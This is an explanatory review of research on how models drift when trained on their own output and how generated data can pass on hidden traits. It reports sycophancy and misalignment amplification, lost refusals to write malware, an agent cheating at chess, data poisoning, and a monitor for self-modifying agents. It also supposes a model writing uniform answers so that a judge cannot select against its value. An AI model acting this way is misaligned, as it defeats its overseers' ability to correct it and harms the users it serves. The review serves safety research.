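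Rare cases are harder to protect, because an average score barely changes when they disappear. If a model stops giving the warning about adrenal failure in the one reply out of 1,000 that needs it, its overall score falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A developer would have to list such cases in advance and test each one after every round.

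## Do values drift when a model trains on its own output?

Values can drift when a model trains on its own output, but copying that output rarely makes a value stronger. Drift is more likely when every round favours answers that show the value, or when training focuses on another task and does nothing to maintain the value. Drift is a separate problem from losing variety, since a model can keep giving varied answers while becoming more flattering or less careful.

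Suppose a model is slightly too willing to agree with users who want to stop taking prednisone. In a copying loop, the next model trains on all of its answers. In a selection loop, a judge chooses which answers the next model trains on, so the fault may grow if the judge rewards agreement. In a task loop, the model might write its own programming problems and train on the solutions that work. Its caution about medicine may fade even though none of those problems mentions medicine.

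### Copying everything

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested copying in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples:

- sycophancy
- misalignment, in the form of reckless financial advice
- misanthropy
- hopelessness
- superstitious optimism
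- "bliss", a mystical and gushing tone
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares

Each of these models then wrote answers or documents, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. That copy wrote the next batch, and so on. Because every round started from the original model, a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed its trait, from 1 to 100, using 12 questions per trait. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplified if

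$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,(s_j - s_{\text{seed}}) \ge 15$$

where *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score after round *j* and *s*<sub>seed</sub> is the score of the model that first received the trait. If that model scored 40, a later one had to reach 55 in the fourth round or afterwards. They chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scores.

Most traits faded or stayed level. In the document setting, where the researchers tested only misalignment, bliss and pessimism about Nvidia, 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait, and only two of those involved misalignment. The researchers tried many small amounts of data to find cases of amplification, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in practice.

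The cases they found were fragile. One chat model became more superstitious over the rounds when it had learned the trait from 24 examples, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared by the sixth round. Larger batches made copying more faithful. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed at about the same level, and in some runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

Roe and colleagues also repeated chat runs that had shown amplification, changing only the random choices made after the first model was trained. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they retrained the first model as well, it grew in only one of 170. The second figure understates how often amplification happens, because the retrained first model often failed to pick up some traits, which left nothing to amplify.

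Amplifying a trait usually damaged the model's text. The most superstitious chat model replied with almost nothing but lucky emojis, and hopeless models kept repeating "I'm sorry". A developer would notice either problem quickly. Sycophantic models were an exception. They wrote fluent praise for users who had stopped taking their medication or wanted essential oils instead of surgery, and never advised against either choice. The praise was repetitive, but a developer who checked only for garbled text could miss the problem.

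### Always preferring the newest model

The same researchers found that DPO amplified traits much more reliably. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, which imitates a company whose users always like the newest version best. Superstition and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly rose. Roe and colleagues report that sycophancy also grew, though their paper gives no scores for it. They consider it a natural candidate for this kind of drift because users may keep preferring agreeable answers.

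When they restarted from the original model in each round, the growth mostly disappeared. A simplified calculation shows why restarting matters so much. Let *d* be the gap between the current model and the original, measured as the difference in the log-odds of an answer that shows the trait. The preference pairs contain only that gap, so suppose a round of training adds a fixed multiple *c* of it to the starting model. Then

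$$d_{\text{next}} = (1 + c)\,d \quad \text{if training carries on from the last model}$$

$$d_{\text{next}} = c\,d \quad \text{if training restarts from the original}$$

In this invented example, the original model gives superstitious answers 10% of the time, the first trained model gives them 20% of the time, and *c* is 0.5.

| Round | Carried on | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
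| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 41% | 12% |
| 3 | 63% | 11% |
| 4 | 87% | 10% |

Both columns use the same rule for choosing answers, but in the first, each gain becomes the starting point for the next, while in the second, each model has to learn the trait again from a weaker signal. Restarting doesn't guarantee that drift will stop, because the restarted model would also drift if *c* were above 1. Roe and colleagues saw some growth after restarts when they combined a constant learning rate (the size of each training step) with a large dataset, but it stopped after the second round.

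DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting model, but this did not prevent the drift. In the runs that continued from the previous round's model, the penalty was measured against that model, so it limited the change in each round but did not pull the model back towards the original.

Carrying the model's weights forward isn't enough by itself to cause amplification. The researchers kept training one model on its own documents without resetting its weights, and found no significant amplification. Those documents gave the model text to imitate, but no rejected answers to move away from.

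The continuous DPO runs are also harder to detect than the copying runs. GPT-4o-mini usually rated their answers as coherent even as the trait grew, although the sentences became much shorter.

### Training on what a judge keeps

A judge usually compares the content of answers and not their age. Animal breeders have long predicted the effect of this kind of selection. If a breeder keeps only the heaviest cattle, the next generation's weight depends on how much the animals differ and how accurately the breeder picks the heavy ones. A small independent project in July 2026 applied the same idea to language models:

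$$\text{change in value} \approx \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}$$

Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the candidate answers to a prompt. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value.

The project trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B either to prefer risky gambles or to describe their own coding habits as insecure. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. For gambling, the project measured the value as the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option.

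Suppose that share is 0.40, the spread is 0.3 and the agreement is 0.5. The expected change is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the share rises to about 0.55. A judge that favored less risky answers just as strongly would lower it to about 0.25. If all six answers were equally risky, the spread would be zero and the judge's preference would have no effect.

The simple product works partly because the judge kept two answers out of six. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to 1. If the judge kept only the best answer, the figure would be 1.27, and the value in the example would move by about 0.19 instead of 0.15. Stricter selection by the same judge should therefore cause faster drift.

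The rule also explains why copying doesn't shift values in a consistent direction. If a loop keeps every answer, the training data has the same average value as the answers, and only chance or imperfect learning can change that average.

The forecasts were fairly good. The average value of the answers the judge kept predicted the model's next value with an average error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. Using only first-round measurements, the rule predicted the value at the end of a run with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Because the experiment was designed to produce change, the no-change forecast is easy to beat, so the 0.118 error is more informative than the improvement.

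Most of the remaining error came from changes in the judge's agreement during a run. As the model changed, the judge saw different answers, and its preferences among them could correlate differently with the value. In one group of runs that differed only in random seed, this raised the value in some runs and lowered it in others. The runs were also short, and the project tested only two small models and two values. A trait such as honesty, which is harder to score than a choice between gambles, may be much harder to forecast.

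Two experiments suggest that developers could use the rule to steer a model. In one, a model's answers had become so similar that its value had stopped changing. Adding answers from the base model let the judge shift the value again. In the other, the value had nearly reached the top of the scale, and switching to a judge that always preferred less risk reversed its direction.

A model could in principle influence this process. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes adjust their behavior based on how it will affect later versions, which some describe as their future selves. A model acting to preserve a value could write six answers that all expressed it, so the judge would have no alternative to select. The spread would then be close to zero, and a developer might take the lack of drift as a sign that the loop was safe.

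### Training for task success

In a task loop, nobody selects for or against the value in question. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined several such loops in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one, Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them, and learns from whether its solutions run correctly, all without outside data. The method works well at its main purpose. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's score on a mathematics test from 54.0% to 72.6%.

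The researchers tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests. The last column shows how often the two coding models refused to write malicious software.

| Starting model | Safe answers on HarmBench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
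| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

A fall of 4.5 points on 400 requests could be due to chance. But all four models also became less safe on two other sets of harmful requests, and the two coding models almost stopped refusing to write malware. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

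The two base models had not yet been trained as assistants, so they had little deliberate safety training to lose. A second loop, SEAgent, started from a model further along in training. It operates a computer and practises on increasingly difficult tasks matched to its current ability. After this practice, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, it had refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, but after practising it opened the editing software and started the task.

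Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the self-written problems from Absolute Zero. They then used the correct solutions to train the 7B coding model with plain SFT instead of reinforcement learning. Its safe answers fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% under reinforcement learning, so the reward for success can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues conclude that pressure to optimise for the task is probably a main cause.

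A simpler explanation is that safety training is easy to disturb. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that safety depends on changes along a few directions in a model's parameters, which later training can easily disrupt. If so, a model would also lose some caution if people had written all the programming problems. Shao and colleagues did not run that comparison, so their results are stronger evidence of a danger from narrow training than of a danger from generated data.

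The spread-times-agreement rule would not have predicted this decline. A correct program is never a refusal, so the training data had no spread in refusals for a judge to act on. The rule can only forecast changes in values that appear in the candidate answers, so a developer has to test for other values separately, even if the training data looks irrelevant to them.

### When only the memory changes

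An agent's behaviour can also change without any training if it saves notes about earlier tasks and reads them before the next one. In a study by Shao and colleagues, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without these notes, but only 54.4% with them.

This kind of change can be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its rate of unsafe decisions had jumped. This was one simulation with ten test questions, so it shows that sudden change is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

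Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this kind of shift an *Alignment Tipping Process*. They trained Qwen3-4B to use a programming tool on mathematics problems, using DPO for one version and a form of reinforcement learning for another. They then added a history of easy problems, solved without the tool, to each model's prompt. After five easy problems, the DPO model's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 59.2% to 28.7%, and its accuracy on them from 62.4% to 49.0%. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, tool use fell from 57.3% to 17.2% and accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%.

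The agent had learned to skip the tool, which made sense on easy problems but not on hard ones. The penalty for using the tool was 0.5 units higher than for answering directly, while a correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or more than 10 on a hard one. Skipping a tool is more a habit than a value, so this is a fairly mild example of lost alignment.

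A second experiment by Han and colleagues tests something closer to values. Eight agents chose whether to collude, which was rewarded only if enough of them did it. Training against collusion reduced it in the first round. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes led more agents to collude, and collusion rose again. When six or eight were needed, early failures led agents to stop, and collusion often fell almost to zero. The agents moved towards whatever had just been rewarded, which in the harder version was the behaviour the training was meant to produce. Han and colleagues also found that alignment training held up in a bargaining game, where agents trained with DPO kept to their assigned roles over six rounds while agents without that training increasingly departed from theirs.

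Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on *SEABENCH*, a benchmark built around a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, health records and finances. The agents could rewrite their instructions, memory or tools, but not their weights. In one case, an agent created a tool that removed private details only when asked, which was convenient for the original task but dangerous in later ones.

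Across every version of a safety test that the researchers tried during their search, agents that had changed themselves failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). This eight-point gap may be too large, because the search kept revising tests towards ones that only the changed agents would fail. The headline result shows a larger gap, with changed agents failing 316 of 720 tests and unchanged agents failing none, but the researchers had selected tests that the unchanged agents passed, so the zero was guaranteed. The changes also raised the share of the 720 tasks that the agents completed from 36% to 47%.

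### Reconciling the results

Roe and colleagues found that traits seldom grew, while Shao and colleagues found that safety kept falling. These results are compatible because the training data differed. Roe's models saw examples of the trait in every round, which helped to maintain it, but Shao's models saw no refusals. Repeatedly training a model on its own output is therefore more worrying when the data leaves out harmlessness than when it consists of the model's ordinary conversations, including its refusals.

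Whether a change is stored in the model's weights affects how far it can go and how easily a developer can undo it. An agent influenced by harmful notes returns to its original behaviour once someone deletes them. In one of Shao's tests, leading models made unsafe choices in many cases when shown a misleading history of past successes, and in none without it. To restore refusals that a model has lost through training, a developer has to train it further or go back to an earlier copy of its weights.

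A company is likely to combine these loops in training. It might use a judge to select conversations, add programming problems the model wrote itself, and train each version starting from the previous one. The judge could then strengthen flattery while the programming problems weakened refusals, and neither experiment alone would be enough to predict the combined result. The benefit of Anthropic's constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the data for that training still included the relevant values.

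### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Restarting from the original model is the best-supported way to avoid amplification under DPO, but it discards whatever the model learned in the last round. A developer could save the data from every round and train a fresh copy on all of it, though this would take more compute. Another option, which Roe and colleagues did not test, would be to continue from the latest model but measure DPO's penalty relative to the original.

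Repairs made after the damage have been less complete. The table shows three that Shao and colleagues tried. In the last row, the agent's workflow had evolved to write three answers and pick one. It tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful when the request was malicious.

| Repair | Measure | Originally | After the loop | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on 1,000 pairs of safety examples | Safe answers, 7B base model | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
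| Telling the agent that its memories are only for reference | Malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Telling the agent to avoid unsafe answers when it picks one | Malicious code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The safety training recovered the largest share of the loss, 72%, but that was only 13 of the 400 answers. The two instructions recovered about a quarter of much larger losses. The instruction about memories did not measurably harm the agent's programming, so it is worth including, though far from sufficient.

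Das and colleagues used a monitor to try to catch failures before they reached the user. It checks an agent's reasoning for risks that the agent has noticed or introduced but not dealt with. On Kimi K2.5, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools. When a tool's code leaks private data, the agent's reasoning can show no sign of the problem, so developers would need to inspect the tools as well.

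None of these experiments tested the most obvious safeguard for a task loop, which is to include safety examples in every round instead of adding them at the end. A useful study would run Absolute Zero with and without these examples, once with problems the model wrote and once with problems people wrote. If the model still refused harmful requests whenever safety examples were included, regardless of who wrote the problems, developers could keep using model-written tasks and focus on what other data they include.

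## Does generated data carry traits nobody put there?

Generated data can pass on a trait that neither people nor AI judges can reliably find in it. The effect is strongest when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it started as the same model. Researchers don't yet know how much it matters in the training of commercial models.

Shao's models probably became less safe after training on harmless-looking programming problems because the training was narrow. But experiments on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, give a separate reason not to trust data just because it looks clean.

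### A love of owls, learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in July 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. One copy of a model, the teacher, receives instructions to love owls and think about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of numbers.
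3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Another copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining replies without seeing the instructions about owls.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Code and written mathematical reasoning also passed on traits. In a more worrying version, the teacher was a model fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned. Its students became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

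Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so the experiment needs a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instructions. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with such controls and tested politicians as well as animals. After training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, a Qwen student gave Donald Trump as its answer about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. The transfer of preferences was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

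### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when the teacher and student were based on different models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. They also gave a mathematical argument for why starting from the same weights helps transfer. An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero, illustrates the argument. Its preference for owls is 3*a* + *b*, and its answer to a number prompt is *a* + 2*b*.

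1. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights in the direction that raises 3*a* + *b* fastest, to *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. Its liking for owls is now 10.
2. Its answer to the number prompt has also changed, from 0 to 5, because both outputs depend on the same weights.
3. The student starts from zero and trains to answer 5. One small step in the direction that raises *a* + 2*b* fastest takes it to *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.
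4. The student's liking for owls is now 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, although its training data contained only a number.

The same weights may have different effects in a different model. If liking for owls were 3*a* − 2*b* in the student, the same step would have lowered it by 0.5.

For a model of any size, let Δ<sub>T</sub> be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* describe how the number answers respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's answers then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by Δ<sub>S</sub> = η*J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, so

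$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's change was a small step that strengthened a trait, the student's step strengthens it too, unless the trait had no effect on the numbers.

The argument covers only one small step near the shared start. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps keep pointing the same way. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small handwritten-digit network with ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. The teacher learned the digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits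 on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

At each training step, only a tiny part of the student's update also improved its digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part, the student copied the meaningless outputs just as well, but its accuracy at recognizing digits fell to 10%. The whole effect evidently came from these small changes adding up in the same direction over many steps.

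In language models, the trait seems to be passed on as something like a steering vector, a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, its numbers passed on almost none of the trait. Different models represent cats with different internal activity, which would explain why the vector rarely transfers from one model to another.

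### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Lists of numbers are unusual training data for an assistant, so Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases of ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences, such as one about a software update. An AI judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed mentions of the animal. After training on 10,000 paraphrases, students chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than control students did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

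The researchers then gave the teacher insults to paraphrase, such as a sentence calling dolphins "vicious bullies". Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than the controls. A second judge and a manual check found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases. No one checked the whole set by hand, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. A filter that looked for praise of dolphins would have passed this data, since nearly all of it insulted dolphins.

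### Is it an artifact of the training method?

Most experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune. It freezes each of the model's large tables of weights, *W*<sub>0</sub>, and trains a small add-on made from two thin tables, *B* and *A*:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here *r* is the rank, which sets how thin the two tables are, and α scales the add-on. A 4,000 by 4,000 table has 16 million weights, while a rank-8 add-on has 64,000.

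In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers. They varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and also tried full training, which changes all the weights. Qwen students of a cat-loving teacher named cats 10.7% of the time at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. Students picked up no trait under full training. The researchers concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings.

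The effect also depended on context. The rank-8 students had trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions. When tested with those instructions left blank, they named cats only 2.6% of the time.

These results weaken the claim that training on a model's output always passes on its traits. They are weaker evidence about the original study's strongest results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models. Nief and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps.

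Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and the peak in the middle disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully trained one 3%. With 500,000 examples, full training passed on the trait strongly too. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times was not an adequate substitute. (Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their figures show what can happen more than what usually does.)

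They suspect that a model with many free weights and few examples can memorise the numbers. With fewer free weights or more examples, a small general change, such as becoming fonder of cats, is an easier way to predict what the teacher wrote. Penalties that limit how far the weights move made the transfer stronger, which fits this explanation. A stronger penalty in DPO also made it stronger, though developers might have expected that penalty to protect the model.

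Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA, but Nief and colleagues were right that the amount of transfer depends heavily on how the student is trained.

### Transfer between different models

The teacher and student do not strictly need to have the same starting point either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models with public training histories, which let them change one thing at a time. The table shows the share of students that ended up preferring the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical rise in preference among those students. Chance alone would rarely put the share above 5%.

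| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

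Traits do transfer between different models, but the effect is usually small. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after training so long that the student's general language ability had declined.

Larger models show similar results. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in a phrase, then had it answer unrelated everyday requests. Training another copy of Qwen on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on Qwen's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

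Using a generator from another family therefore looks like a partial safeguard. But alignment data often comes from the same model it will train, as when a model revises its own answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also delete added instructions before training on the answers, which gives their training the same structure as the owl experiment. Some of the benefit of good instructions, and any unwanted side effect they had on the generator, may reach the student in this hidden way, though none of these studies tested that.

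### What reading the data can miss

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AI classifiers and similar checks did not reliably detect the trait in the original study's data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Generated data sometimes contains detectable traces of the teacher's trait. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared, and these kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models. Counting the numbers might therefore have revealed the trait. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a student picks up a teacher's preference, such as love for the United Kingdom, from its answers to ordinary requests, even after a judge removes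 every answer that seems to hint at the preference. Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the preference in such data, which people and AI judges could often identify. Those traces may also explain why phantom transfer works between different models.

Human-written text can carry a trait if a model selects the text. Feng and colleagues took existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers and kept those where a model's preference for the preferred answer increased most when it was instructed to love owls. Training on these pairs with DPO made a small model bring owls into its stories. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, shifted a model's favourite animal without a teacher by choosing which random numbers it learned from.

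In another common method, the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies only the probability it would give each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that this passed on a liking for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the effect came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which someone checking the text would not see.

A developer cannot always tell whether data is safe by checking each dataset separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that bad examples with little effect on their own could create a hidden fault once the researchers added clean ones (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, 2026).

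### Testing the generator and the student

Because the data may look clean, a developer also has to test the model that wrote it and the model trained on it. Testing the generator comes first because it can prevent the problem. Anthropic relied on such a test when it chose a better-behaved model to write its advice data. The developer still has to test the trained model because the transfer of traits is hard to predict. Comparing that model with one trained on another generator's data would help show whether a change came from the generator.

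Narrow tests can miss the trait. Many of Feng's student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only to predict its number lists, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of the others, so a test without women's names would have missed the trait.

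### How strong is the evidence at production scale?

Several independent groups have reproduced subliminal learning, so its existence is well established. It is still unclear how much it matters for commercial training. Most studies concern favourite animals, use models with at most a few billion parameters, and train the student on data from a single teacher. Companies mix data from many sources, which might weaken the effect, but they also use far more data, which strengthened it in Feng's experiments.

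In the experiment closest to a serious alignment failure, Dubiński and colleagues steered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat at computer chess, then trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry much more information than the numbers alone. Teaching the French rule with ordinary text, without those probabilities, took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the student followed the rule less often. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much such transfer matters in production.
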